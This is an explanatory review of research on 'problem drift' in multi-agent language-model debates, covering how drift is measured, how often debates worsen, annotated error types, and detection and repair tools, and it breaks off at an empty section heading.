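# Problem drift in debates between language models

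## What problem drift is and how it is measured

In multi-agent debate, a researcher gives the same task to several instances of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These instances, called agents, discuss the task over repeated turns and settle on one answer. In each turn, which many papers call a round, every agent speaks once. Researchers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, but sometimes the discussion leads them from a good answer to a worse one, a decline called problem drift.

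Early results gave little reason to worry about problem drift. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, then showed each copy the other two answers and asked it for an updated one. On arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67% right, a majority vote among separate answers 69%, and the debate 82%. Some debates ended with the agents confidently affirming a wrong answer, but accuracy on arithmetic rose with more turns up to about four and then levelled off.

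In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) ran debates for seven turns and scored the joint answer after every turn to see whether it got worse. It did in some debates on each of the ten tasks they tried. EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, published the paper in its Findings volume in March 2026.

### Three agents, seven turns

Before each debate, a separate call to the model generates three expert roles suited to the question, one at a time so that each new expert complements the earlier ones. For a question about a passage from *Jane Eyre*, the roles were a literary analyst, a language expert and a "reluctant reader".

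The three agents then speak in order. Each gets a prompt with the task, its role, the current answer and the recent messages, plus instructions to improve the answer and think step by step. An agent replies AGREE if it accepts the answer. Otherwise it replies DISAGREE, explains why and proposes a better answer.

All agents see one another's messages, but only those from the current turn so far and the turn before it, along with the last answer the group voted for. By turn four, they can no longer see an argument from turn two unless an agent has repeated it. This may make it easier for an agent to reopen a question the group had settled, since the reasons for settling it are no longer visible.

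Each turn has to end with one joint answer, and Becker and colleagues used two ways of getting it. Under voting, the agents vote among the proposals, and a random draw breaks ties (only 0.65% of votes needed one). Under consensus, the agents share a single draft, and each edits it directly when it speaks. The main results come from voting among instances of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Runs with consensus and with Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, serve as comparisons.

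The tasks range from translating a sentence or summarising a news article to answering multiple-choice questions in science, algebra and ethics. One dataset tests whether a model can follow detailed instructions.

Every debate in the main experiment runs for the full seven turns, even if the agents have already agreed. In 99% of cases they first agreed within two turns, and a system that stopped at agreement would not have run the later ones. Becker and colleagues chose this design deliberately, to see what prolonged interaction does and whether a debate that goes wrong can recover. An agent may always reply AGREE, but the prompt keeps asking for improvements to an answer that everyone has already accepted, so the design cannot separate the effect of more discussion from the effect of that repeated request.

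### Where the term came from

The term "problem drift" is a few months older than this experiment. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) compared debates with a single model that reasons step by step before it answers. The debates did better on questions that need planning and on ethical questions, but clearly worse on translation. The single model scored 36.6 on BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the reference. The debates scored between 24.9 and 30.0, depending on how the agents took turns and which messages each agent could see.

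Becker's explanation was that the agents could have reached the reference translation quickly but kept discussing it, each favouring its own preferences. Sometimes they gave several translations when the task required one. Becker called this problem drift, by analogy with "task drift", an existing term for how various inputs can influence even a single model's output.

Unlike the later experiment, the 2024 study let debates end at agreement. For the first five turns all three agents had to accept the draft; after that a majority was enough, and after seven turns the latest draft became the answer. The software behind both studies, which Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, describe, allows either rule. Most debates in the 2024 study were over within three turns. Becker sorted them by length and set beside each group the single model's score on the same questions:

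| Task and measure | Debate: 1 turn | 2–3 turns | 4 or more | Single model: 1 turn | 2–3 turns | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (ROUGE-L) | 47.3 | 45.9 | 44.1 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Summary (ROUGE-L) | 28.5 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 28.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 34.8 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| Reading comprehension, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 45.4 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
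| Planning questions, StrategyQA (accuracy) | 62.2 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| Ethical questions (accuracy) | 93.5 | 86.5 | 47.1 | 82.9 | 79.1 | 76.5 |

(ROUGE-L and F1 are, like BLEU, measures of overlap with the reference. The turn counts over the single model's columns are those of the debates on the same questions.)

On ethical questions, accuracy was 93.5% in debates that ended after one turn but 47.1% in those that lasted four turns or more, a drop Becker calls "alignment collapse". Scores on StrategyQA rose from 62.2 to 69.1, and Becker considers it the only task that benefits from long discussion. Reading comprehension scores stayed about the same.

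The table does not isolate the effect of extra turns on an answer, because the debates were not assigned a length. They ran long because the agents could not agree, and agents are more likely to disagree over hard questions. On the questions that the agents debated longest, the single model also did worse on almost every task, so some of the decline would have occurred without any debate.

Difficulty probably explains only part of the drop, and a small part if the single model's score is a fair measure of difficulty. Among the ethical questions, the single model scored about 6 points lower on those with the longest debates than on those with the shortest, while the debates scored 46 points lower. But the single model's score is only a rough measure, and the figure of 47.1% may rest on very few debates. Each sample had just 115 ethical questions, most debates ended early, and 8 right answers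 out of 17 would give that percentage.

Running every debate for seven turns controls for question difficulty, because the researcher can compare the answers to the same question after turn one and turn seven. But it also changes what "long debate" means. Debates in the 2024 study were long because the agents still disagreed, while those in the later study were usually long because the software kept going after the agents had agreed.

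### FOCUS, drift and recovery

To score a debate turn by turn, Becker and colleagues need the reference answer, meaning the answer that the dataset counts as correct and that the agents never see. Write sᵣ for the score of the joint answer after turn r, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). FOCUS is the change in that score from one turn to the next:

FOCUSᵣ = sᵣ − sᵣ₋₁

It lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the answer got worse during turn r.

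The *Jane Eyre* debate is the most drastic case. The question is how the housekeeper, Mrs. Fairfax, differs from the narrator, and the reference answer is option B, that she is more willing to take people at face value. In turn one, the literary analyst proposed B and the other two agreed. In turn two, the analyst supported B again, but the reluctant reader objected that it, "while accurate, might not fully convey the nuances", and proposed option F, that Mrs. Fairfax is more reserved in her observations. The language expert switched to F, and F won the vote. The score fell from 1 to 0 in a single turn, so FOCUS₂ = −1. If the debate had stopped as soon as all three agreed, it would have ended after turn one with the right answer.

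Scores for free-text tasks are finer-grained but harder to interpret. Translations, summaries and paraphrases are scored with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how closely an answer resembles the reference. An answer can lose points simply because it is worded differently. In one translation debate, the agents replaced "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" with a version that uses "assertion" for "statement" and "presumptuous" for "arrogant". A German speaker might accept either, but the reference contained "such a statement would be arrogant", and the example's BLEU score fell from 56.6 to 0. BERTScore penalizes synonyms less than BLEU does, but it also compares the answer with one particular wording.

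Problem drift is a negative sum of FOCUS values. A debate has drifted by turn n, with strength θ, if

FOCUS₂ + FOCUS₃ + … + FOCUSₙ = θ, where θ is below zero.

(In *Stay Focused* the sum starts at turn one, but turn one has no earlier answer to subtract, so in practice it starts at turn two. The printed definition also lets θ equal zero, which would make every unchanged debate a drifting one. The count of worsening debates uses only sums below zero.)

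The sum is simpler than it looks. Written out, it is

(s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₁

because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the last score minus the first. So a debate drifts over seven turns if its answer after turn seven scores lower than its answer after turn one, and the path between them makes no difference. A slow slide and a sudden drop of the same size count the same. This fits poorly with the definition that Becker and colleagues give in words, a "systematic decay" in performance as agents "gradually diverge from the initial task". The formula tests for neither a system nor a gradual course. On a multiple-choice question the score can only jump.

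Recovery means that the score comes back after a fall. In the formula, a debate recovers if its score is below s₁ after some turn and then, after any later turn, is at s₁ or above. Take a multiple-choice debate whose seven answers score 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCUS | – | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
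| Sum so far | – | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The debate drifts at turn three. At turn five the sum is back to zero, so the debate counts as recovered. At turn seven the agents lose the right answer again, and the debate ends with a wrong answer. Because the definition doesn't require a recovery to last, the recovery rate is always at least as high as the share of drifting debates that end well, and it can be higher.

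A debate that scores 0, 1, 0 finds the right answer and then loses it, yet the changes between its turns sum to zero. Comparing the last turn with the first therefore leaves this debate out, while counting debates with any negative turn would include it. With graded scores, the formula can also count recoveries that the written definition would exclude. The definition describes recovery as a return to the level before the fall, but the formula requires only a return to the level of the first turn. Scores of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 meet the formula, although the debate never gets back to 0.8. The measure is still usable, but the rates of drift and recovery it gives depend on which turns are compared.

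### Measuring the talk instead of the answer

FOCUS is based only on answers. Becker and colleagues also tried a more literal measure of drift, which checks whether the agents are still talking about the task. They used a small language model to turn the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They also embedded the three messages of each turn, averaged those embeddings, and calculated how close the average was to the task's embedding. A fall in that similarity from one turn to the next would mean that the conversation was moving away from the task.

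On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, both measures had their sharpest average fall at the start of the debate (−2.32 for FOCUS, −6.86 for the similarity version). They were otherwise almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.024, where 1 means that two measures rank cases identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

Becker and colleagues kept the score-based version. Their main reason is that embeddings capture complex reasoning poorly: agents may discuss several parts of a question, seem to wander, and still combine the parts into the right answer. They add that the similarity measure favours certain kinds of error, such as failing to do what the task asks, and they wanted to study the causes of drift without building one into the definition. They considered giving recent turns more weight but decided against it because that would penalise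 a detour from which the agents later return.

These are good reasons, but the choice changes what "drift" means. FOCUS measures whether an answer got worse, regardless of whether the discussion went off topic. The *Jane Eyre* agents never stopped discussing Mrs. Fairfax, yet their debate gets the worst possible value. Three agents who spent a turn discussing the Brontë sisters and then voted for option B again would get a zero. The correlation of 0.024 does not prove that going off topic is harmless, since an average over three long messages might miss much of it. It does mean that a drift figure based on FOCUS is not, by itself, evidence that the agents strayed from the problem, so finding out what went wrong requires reading the debates.

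## How often debates get worse, and which errors accompany it

Becker and colleagues report two counts for their ten datasets: debates whose answer lost score at any turn, and those whose answer scored lower after turn seven than after turn one. The table covers debates in which instances of Llama-3.1-70B decided by voting. It shows the first count and how many of those debates recovered. Each figure is an average over three runs.

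| Task | Dataset | Drift at any point | Share of these that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | ETPC | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translation | WMT19 | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| News summary | XSum | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Detailed instructions | IFEval | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Everyday morality | ETHICS | 15.5% | 45.4% |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | WinoGrande | 14.9% | 39.4% |
| Expert-written science questions | GPQA | 13.3% | 23.3% |
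| Exam questions | MMLU-Pro | 13.1% | 25.9% |
| Algebra problems | AQUA-RAT | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Planning questions | StrategyQA | 6.6% | 18.5% |

About three quarters or more of free-text debates drifted, compared with 7% to 16% of multiple-choice debates. Becker and colleagues suggest that a list of options keeps agents on track, which is plausible because an agent can rephrase its reasoning without changing the letter it picks. They also suggest that complex problems leave less room for needless changes. That fits the low rates for StrategyQA and AQUA-RAT, but GPQA is also very hard, and its debates drifted twice as often as those on StrategyQA.

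Complexity doesn't explain recovery well either, since algebra debates recovered about twice as often as planning debates. The StrategyQA figure is also based on very few cases, since about 22 of its 330 debates drifted in each run and about four of those recovered.

On ethical questions, this study found nothing comparable to the "alignment collapse" reported in Becker's 2024 study. Only 15.5% of the ETHICS debates lost a right answer at any turn, so seven turns of debate cannot have lowered accuracy by more than 15.5 points. This is one more reason to distrust the earlier result, although the two studies used different samples of questions.

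### Answers lost and answers gained

On MMLU-Pro, 8.7% of debates ended with a worse answer than they had after turn one and 4.0% with a better one, so accuracy fell from 60.3% to 55.7%. On GPQA, 8.7% got worse and 8.1% got better. Across all six multiple-choice datasets, 411 of 5,486 debates got worse and 286 got better. The other 87% had the same score after turn seven as after turn one.

In MMLU-Pro, 13.1% of debates drifted at some point, and 8.7% ended worse than they started. Most of the gap comes from debates that drifted and then recovered. Debates that drifted and never recovered make up 9.7%, and the remaining difference of 1 percentage point is probably debates that started wrong, found the right answer and lost it again.

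The net change in accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at the start. The MMLU-Pro agents lost roughly 14% of their right answers and corrected roughly 10% of their wrong ones. These rates are fairly close, and accuracy fell partly because the agents started with more right answers than wrong ones.

Half of the drop in performance on MMLU-Pro came in turn two, and another fifth in turn three. No later turn changed the average by more than 0.63 points. In turn two, the agents start for the first time from an answer the group has already voted for, and they are prompted to improve it.

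Other studies of similar questions found a much better ratio of corrections to new errors. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each between three copies of the same model. Discussion corrected 804 wrong majorities and turned 253 correct ones wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers eight datasets and several open models. On exam questions, 13.2% of debates went from a wrong majority to a right one, and only 1.4% went the other way. Ethical questions were the exception, with 3.3% of debates moving to a right majority and 12.3% to a wrong one.

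Much of the difference probably comes from where the count starts. In both of these studies, the agents first answer separately and the researchers count from those answers, so their results include any gain from the first exchange. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, the second and third agents have already replied to the first agent before the turn-one vote, so the count starts after any gain from that exchange. Their drift figures therefore measure the effect of further discussion on an answer the group has already discussed once.

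The timing of the losses is similar, though. Li and colleagues traced 149 of their 253 lost majorities to the first round of discussion.

### A strange result with gpt-5-mini

In an appendix, Becker and colleagues report the MMLU-Pro experiment with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model about a year newer than Llama-3.1. Of 355 debates, 58.9% ended with a worse answer, 29.9% ended with a better one, and none were correct throughout.

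Taken at face value, the figures mean that every group with the right answer after turn one had lost it by turn seven, while almost three quarters of the groups that started wrong ended up right. This seems implausible, because agents that can correct most wrong answers should also keep at least a few right ones.

A fault in how the software extracted or scored the answers seems more likely. The model's accuracy after turn one also suggests this, since it was 58.9%, slightly below that of the older Llama model. The paper does not explain the pattern, and until someone repeats the experiment, the result is poor evidence that newer models drift more.

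### Why free-text answers seem to drift so often

For translations, summaries and paraphrases, even a slight drop in similarity to the reference text counts as drift. Becker and colleagues note that agents often propose minor wording changes in these tasks, and almost any such change will alter the score slightly.

If each change were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, a debate with three changes would have an 87.5% chance of at least one fall. The drift rate would then be close to the 88.6% for paraphrases, even though the answers had not got worse on average.

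A fall in score can mean very little. In the German translation debate, an agent in the role of a native English speaker asked for a more formal version, while granting that the existing one was suitable for general use. Two changes of wording then took the BLEU score to 0.

The score is zero because BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four words scores zero whatever else it matches. The new translation even contains a word from the reference, "presumptuous", that the old one lacked. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that BLEU may penalise valid rephrasing. Becker and colleagues measured drift with BERTScore, which is less strict about wording, but they counted even a tiny fall as drift.

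People would also do badly on such a test. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored each person's summary of a document against other people's summaries of it. The average ROUGE-L score was between 25 and 29 out of 100. In one set of news articles, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article were on average about 35 points apart on a measure of shared words. Measures that compare meaning were steadier when they ranked whole systems, but ranking systems is easier than deciding whether one rewording made a single summary worse.

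The falls in score are probably not all noise, though. Only 8.5% of the translations that drifted climbed back to their turn-one level, and more should have if changes of wording moved the scores up and down at random. Most stayed further from the reference, perhaps because they got worse, or perhaps because the agents kept replacing plain words with fancier ones. The similarity score would fall in either case.

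For these reasons, the free-text figures of 75% to 89% don't reliably show what share of debates went wrong. The multiple-choice figures are much easier to interpret.

### Eight types of error

Becker and colleagues looked for the errors behind drift in 200 debates, 20 from each dataset, that ended with a lower score than they began with. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to explain each decline and ChatGPT-4o to condense the 200 explanations into 26 labels. They then removed overlapping labels by hand, leaving eight types of error.

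Three doctoral students and five research assistants, all in natural language processing, used these labels to annotate 170 excerpts from drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the three messages from the turn before the score fell and the three from the turn in which it fell. The annotators looked for errors in the later three messages and could choose more than one label.

| Error type | Examples of what it covers | Excerpts (of 170) |
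|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | Repetition, circular discussion | 60 (35%) |
| Low-quality feedback | Excessive criticism, excessive agreement | 45 (26%) |
| Lack of clarity | Overanalysis, insignificant changes | 43 (25%) |
| Task non-compliance | Going off topic, not following instructions | 35 (21%) |
| Knowledge gap | Invented facts, assumptions | 28 (16%) |
| Logical error | Faulty reasoning, lack of common sense | 28 (16%) |
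| Low-quality engagement | Minimal participation, ignoring other agents | 25 (15%) |
| Linguistic error | Bad grammar, lack of fluency | 23 (14%) |

The annotators chose "other" for 8 excerpts and "none of these" for 29. The excerpts and labels form a public dataset called DRIFTEval. *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) gives its licence as CC0, which lets anyone reuse it freely.

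Some of the errors could have led a group to abandon a correct answer. One question asked what percentage of 13- to 15-year-olds in China had been in a physical fight at school within a year. The group had the right answer, 19%, when an agent in the role of a global health researcher cited a nonexistent 2015 survey report that put the figure at 29%. Another agent, in the role of a World Health Organization data analyst, vouched for the report, and in the next turn all three agents agreed on 29%.

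The most common label, lack of progress, is harder to connect to a falling score. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that agents that only repeat themselves leave the answer unchanged. They think that agents with nothing left to add start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse.

In one debate, the agents had to repeat a question about *The Lord of the Rings* word for word and then name the actor who played Gandalf. They did both in turn one. In turn two, an agent playing a pop culture enthusiast added that Ian McKellen had played two versions of the wizard and put the heading "Repeated Question" above the question. The new answer failed the test.

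### How one agent can overturn a right answer

In the "Option B-variant" debate, the agents abandoned the correct answer for one that was not among the four options. They had to explain why a protein, X, binds to a stretch of human DNA that lacks the sequence X normally recognises. Another protein, Y, also binds there, and the DNA contains the sequence Y recognises. The correct answer, option B, is that X binds in cooperation with Y.

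In turn two, all three agents endorsed B, and it won the vote. In turn three, the molecular biologist and the bioinformatics specialist endorsed it again. The epigenomics researcher had called B "robust and convincing" one turn earlier, but now objected that there was no direct evidence that X and Y interact. It proposed an "Option B-variant", in which Y binds nearby and changes how the DNA is packaged, which lets X in. The variant won the vote. The task allowed only A, B, C or D, so the score fell from 1 to 0.

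Becker and colleagues use this debate to illustrate task non-compliance. That's fair, but the label doesn't capture the odd fact that the variant won even though two of the three agents had endorsed B in the same turn.

The same thing happened in another of their examples, a question about which Americans tend to feel shame when they admit a family problem to a counsellor. Two agents endorsed the right answer, but the third offered "an alternative perspective" and a different answer, which won the vote.

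In both debates the dissenter spoke last, so nobody could reply before the vote. Becker and colleagues had chosen voting partly to avoid bias from speaking order. Two selected examples can't show how often the last speaker prevails, but they suggest that some right answers last through the discussion and then lose the vote, a failure that none of the eight error types describes.

### How far the labels can be trusted

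No excerpt had two annotators, so we can't check whether two people would have chosen the same labels. They might often have disagreed, because the types overlap. Becker and colleagues present the German translation debate as an example of lack of progress, but it would fit equally well under "insignificant changes", which they list under lack of clarity, or "excessive criticism", listed under low-quality feedback.

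The 29 excerpts marked "none of these" are also hard to interpret, because annotators were told to use this label both when a debate was not really drifting and when no other label fitted. Becker and colleagues treat the resulting 17% as an upper bound on how often human judgement and their score disagree about drift, but it could easily be too low. An annotator who saw the translators repeating themselves would probably choose "lack of progress", even if both translations seemed equally good.

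Annotators gave only 35 of the 170 excerpts, about a fifth, the label for going off topic or not following instructions, even though the name "problem drift" suggests agents that wander away from their task.

A bigger problem is that nobody annotated stable debates for comparison. Agents may repeat themselves just as often in debates where the answer doesn't change. They probably repeat themselves a lot there, since nearly all groups agreed within two turns and then had to keep talking until turn seven.

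Pitre and colleagues compared failed and successful debates using their own list of errors, which they built from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Language models did most of the labelling. As a check, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and their choices of broad category overlapped by 82%. The researchers then looked for the same errors in 500 debates that ended in a right answer and found at least one in 91.2% of them.

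Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones, and mistakes in handling evidence were also about equally common in both. The big differences were in how agents dealt with mistakes. They agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and stuck to a wrong reading of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

Some of that contrast is to be expected, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it. Most of the failed debates also had a wrong majority from the start, so they did not drift in the sense that FOCUS measures. But the equal rate of reasoning errors is a reason for caution about DRIFTEval, whose annotators found logical errors in 16% of drifting excerpts and might have found as many in stable ones. The labels show which errors accompany drift, but to show that one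 of them causes it, researchers would have to prevent that error and see whether the groups then keep their right answers.

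## Detecting drift and repairing the debate

Becker and colleagues built two repairs for drifting debates, one of which warns the agents about the eight types of error. In some experiments, the software scores each turn against the reference answer and triggers a repair when the score falls. Outside an experiment there is no reference answer, so a model called DRIFTJudge estimates from the agents' answers whether the debate has got worse.

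### How the tools work

From turn two onwards, DRIFTJudge receives the task, the joint answer from the previous turn (labelled A) and the new joint answer (labelled B), and chooses the better answer. If it chooses A, the turn counts as drifting.

Its prompt is a general one for comparing two chatbot replies and doesn't mention drift. The criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Some of these could favour the wrong answer. In the debate about the actor who played Gandalf, for instance, the more detailed answer failed the test. The prompt also doesn't allow a tie, although the answer to a multiple-choice question usually stays the same from one turn to the next.

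After a flag, the software applies one of the two repairs. Regenerate deletes the turn and runs it again, but only once. The agents may reply differently the second time because the model chooses its words partly at random.

DRIFTPolicy leaves the bad turn in place and adds a fourth agent, which writes one message of advice at the end of that turn. Its prompt begins "The current discussion is going badly", lists the error types with examples, and instructs the agent to give concise feedback on the group's habits. The three debaters can't read the advice until the next turn, so it comes too late if the answer gets worse in turn seven. Because the prompt covers all the error types at once, a successful repair would not show which type caused the problem.

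### Most of the alarms are false

On MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge flagged 57% of the turns in which the answer got worse (recall) and left 92% of the other turns unflagged (specificity). Overall, 91% of its verdicts were correct, but only 15% of its flags were (precision). The first version of the paper, which used a different judge model, reported a recall of 50% and a precision of 11%.

The paper gives only these rates. The following table is a calculation from them, for 1,000 pairs of consecutive turns:

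| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer got worse | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Answer did not get worse | 78 | 898 | 976 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

The figure of 24 fits the drift counts, since an average MMLU-Pro debate had 0.14 worsening turns among its six comparisons, or about 2.3%.

The judge is 91% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would reach almost 98%. Becker and colleagues put more weight on specificity, because intervening in a healthy debate wastes computing time and may itself cause drift. They are right to do so, but a specificity of 92% is too low when real drift is this rare. With six comparisons per debate, the judge would raise roughly one alarm for every two debates, and about six in seven alarms would be false.

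Part of this looks avoidable. On a multiple-choice question, the score can't fall unless the chosen option changes, so a simple program could rule out drift in every pair of answers that choose the same option before a model judges the rest. That wouldn't help with translations or summaries, where the wording changes all the time.

### Where the 31% comes from

The main claim for DRIFTPolicy is that it mitigates 31% of drift cases. This figure dates from the first version of the paper, from February 2025, which used Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a version of Llama built for comparing answers, as the judge. Without intervention, 36 of 373 MMLU-Pro debates drifted and never recovered. With DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy, 25 did, a reduction of 30.6%. With Regenerate, about 28 did.

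The published paper has a different table, in which the reference answers trigger the repairs. This means there are no missed cases or false alarms, so the repairs should be most effective here. DRIFTPolicy reduced the number of drifting debates by 19%, from 49.0 to 39.7, which is well short of 31%. Regenerate, which simply runs the turn again, reduced it by 27%, to 35.7.

The two experiments measure slightly different things. The earlier figure of 36 excludes debates that recovered. The later figure of 49.0 is 13.1% of 373, and 13.1% is the share of MMLU-Pro debates that drifted at any point.

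This makes DRIFTPolicy's 19% hard to explain. The fourth agent gives advice only after the answer has got worse once, so it can help the group recover or prevent a second decline, but it can't prevent the first. If 39.7 is also a count of debates that drifted at any point, the advice can't have produced the reduction, and the most likely cause is chance differences between runs. The reduction would make more sense if the count left out debates that recovered because of the advice. Regenerate doesn't have this problem, because it removes the turn where the answer got worse.

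### What the repairs do to accuracy

Fewer drifting debates would matter most if the groups also ended up with more right answers. This table gives the percentage of right answers on MMLU-Pro after one turn and after seven, with DRIFTJudge triggering the repairs:

| Model and decision rule | No repair: turn 1 | Turn 7 | DRIFTPolicy: turn 1 | Turn 7 | Regenerate: turn 1 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
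| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.32 | 55.67 | 63.27 | 60.14 | 58.98 | 56.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 59.70 | 57.46 | 60.80 | 56.72 | 61.16 | 57.80 |
| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.90 | 39.23 | 40.21 | 39.41 | 42.27 | 38.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 43.61 | 41.17 | 41.91 | 39.50 | 39.71 | 35.69 |

DRIFTPolicy's best result was for Llama with voting, where the debates ended at 60.14%, compared with 55.67% without it. But the debates with DRIFTPolicy were already about 3 points ahead after the first turn, before it could intervene, because DRIFTJudge needs two turns to compare. Its advice might therefore have added only the remaining 1.5 points or so.

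The scores after turn one also show how much the results vary by chance. All three sets of Llama voting debates followed the same procedure up to that point, yet their accuracy ranged from 58.98% to 63.27%. That gap of about 4.3 points is larger than a final difference of 1.5 points.

For Qwen2-7B with voting, Becker and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.08 points with DRIFTPolicy, compared with 3.66 without it. Their scores, 40.21 and 39.41, give a fall of 0.80, so the reported figure probably has a misplaced digit. Even the corrected figure overstates how much DRIFTPolicy helped, because the debates that used it started 2.7 points lower and ended at 39.41%, almost the same as the 39.23% without it.

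With consensus, both repairs increased Llama's decline, from 2.23 points without a repair to 4.08 with DRIFTPolicy and 3.37 with Regenerate. False alarms may be part of the reason, since a group that has the right answer may change it when told that its discussion is going badly.

The repairs add little time. An average debate took 7.06 seconds without them, 8.5% longer with DRIFTPolicy and 17% longer with Regenerate. Still, in all four rows of the table, an unrepaired debate was more accurate after one turn than either kind of repaired debate was after seven, and stopping there would also have taken less time.

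### Why not just stop after one turn?

Becker and colleagues give two reasons for not always stopping a debate when it drifts. Some debates improve later, and some systems cannot stop because their agents have to keep working together.

Continuing past turn one corrected a wrong answer in 286 of the 5,486 multiple-choice debates. If a group could identify those debates in advance and continue only them, accuracy would be 5.2 points higher than after turn one. Continuing every debate to turn seven lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, because more debates got worse than better.

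The second reply is reasonable, but the experiments don't test such systems. Each of the ten tasks requires a single answer, which the group could have submitted after the first turn.

Simple stopping rules have done about as well as more complex ones so far. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answer a question separately and then revise their answers over further rounds. In each round, every copy read the replies of two others picked at random. On five sets of questions, mostly about science and mathematics, average accuracy was 76.87% after 14 rounds and 77.33% when the debate always stopped at round three. The shorter debates used about a fifth as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

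Wang and colleagues also tried two rules that stop the debate based on the agents' answers. The first stops it when the majority answer has stayed the same over two successive updates, and reached 76.13% accuracy. The second also requires that the agents mostly agree and have mostly stopped changing their answers, and reached 77.20%. These differences are too small to rank the rules by accuracy, but the fixed stop used the least compute and needed no tuning.

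Stopping debates at a fixed round can still reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues scored the same debates at round three and at round 14. GPT-4.1 rose from 91.33% to 96.00% on school mathematics problems, so stopping at round three would have lowered its accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, fell from 58.67% to 54.67% on difficult science questions. The best stopping point for one model or task may therefore not suit another.

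### Stopping when two different models agree

Agreement between agents is a weak signal to stop a debate when they are all copies of one model and have read each other's arguments. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, make agreement more informative by asking two different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to answer separately. They skip the debate if the answers match.

On MMLU, an older and easier set of exam questions than MMLU-Pro, the two models agreed on 80% of the questions without debate, and 92% of those answers were right. They debated the rest. The software ended a debate if the models came to agree or if they got stuck, either by keeping different answers for two consecutive rounds or by swapping answers twice in a row. It then put the question to a vote among additional agents, some of which worked from scratch while others read a summary of the debate.

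The swapping rule targets a kind of instability that DRIFTJudge could easily misclassify. If one model moves from answer A to answer B while the other moves from B to A, neither is making progress, and detecting this doesn't require judging which answer is better.

The first check, which skips the debate when the models' answers match, mostly saved tokens. When Liu and colleagues switched it off, accuracy on MMLU was 86.36% instead of 86.30%, and the models used twice as many tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the science questions in GPQA, accuracy was 54.04% with the check and 51.52% without it. That is a difference of five questions out of 198, so it is only weak evidence that unnecessary debate had been turning correct answers into wrong ones.

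When the system relied on agreement between copies of a single model instead of two different models, its overall accuracy fell to 82.77% on MMLU and 47.98% on GPQA-Diamond.

### Training a moderator

A group can also lose a right answer in the vote, as in the "Option B-variant" debate, and a stopping rule alone doesn't prevent this. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to end the debate and choose the final answer.

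The moderator reads the question and the two debaters' latest replies, then either continues the debate, up to five rounds, or stops it and gives an answer. In the main experiment, the moderator and both debaters are copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The moderator learned by trial and error on recorded debates about 1,000 questions, with rewards for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, continuing when neither did, and giving the right answer when it stopped.

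Averaged over five sets of questions, debates decided by majority vote got 52.0% right, and debates with the trained moderator got 57.3%. Hu and colleagues then tested the moderator's two jobs separately. When the moderator decided only when to stop, and a majority vote chose the answer, the average was 52.3%. When every debate had the same length and the moderator only chose the answer, it was 51.9%, so neither job explains the gain by itself. The moderator seems to do well when it can stop the debate at a point where it can identify a right answer.

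Training the moderator reduced the errors relevant to drift, in which it gives a wrong answer even though a debater proposed the right one. On 500 MMLU questions, a moderator with the same instructions but no training made this error in 77 of the 385 debates in which a debater had proposed the right answer. After training, this happened in 15 of 351. These errors can include cases where the debaters abandoned the right answer and cases where it was still under consideration at the end. Hu and colleagues don't separate the two, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing drift.

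### Training the debaters to be steadier

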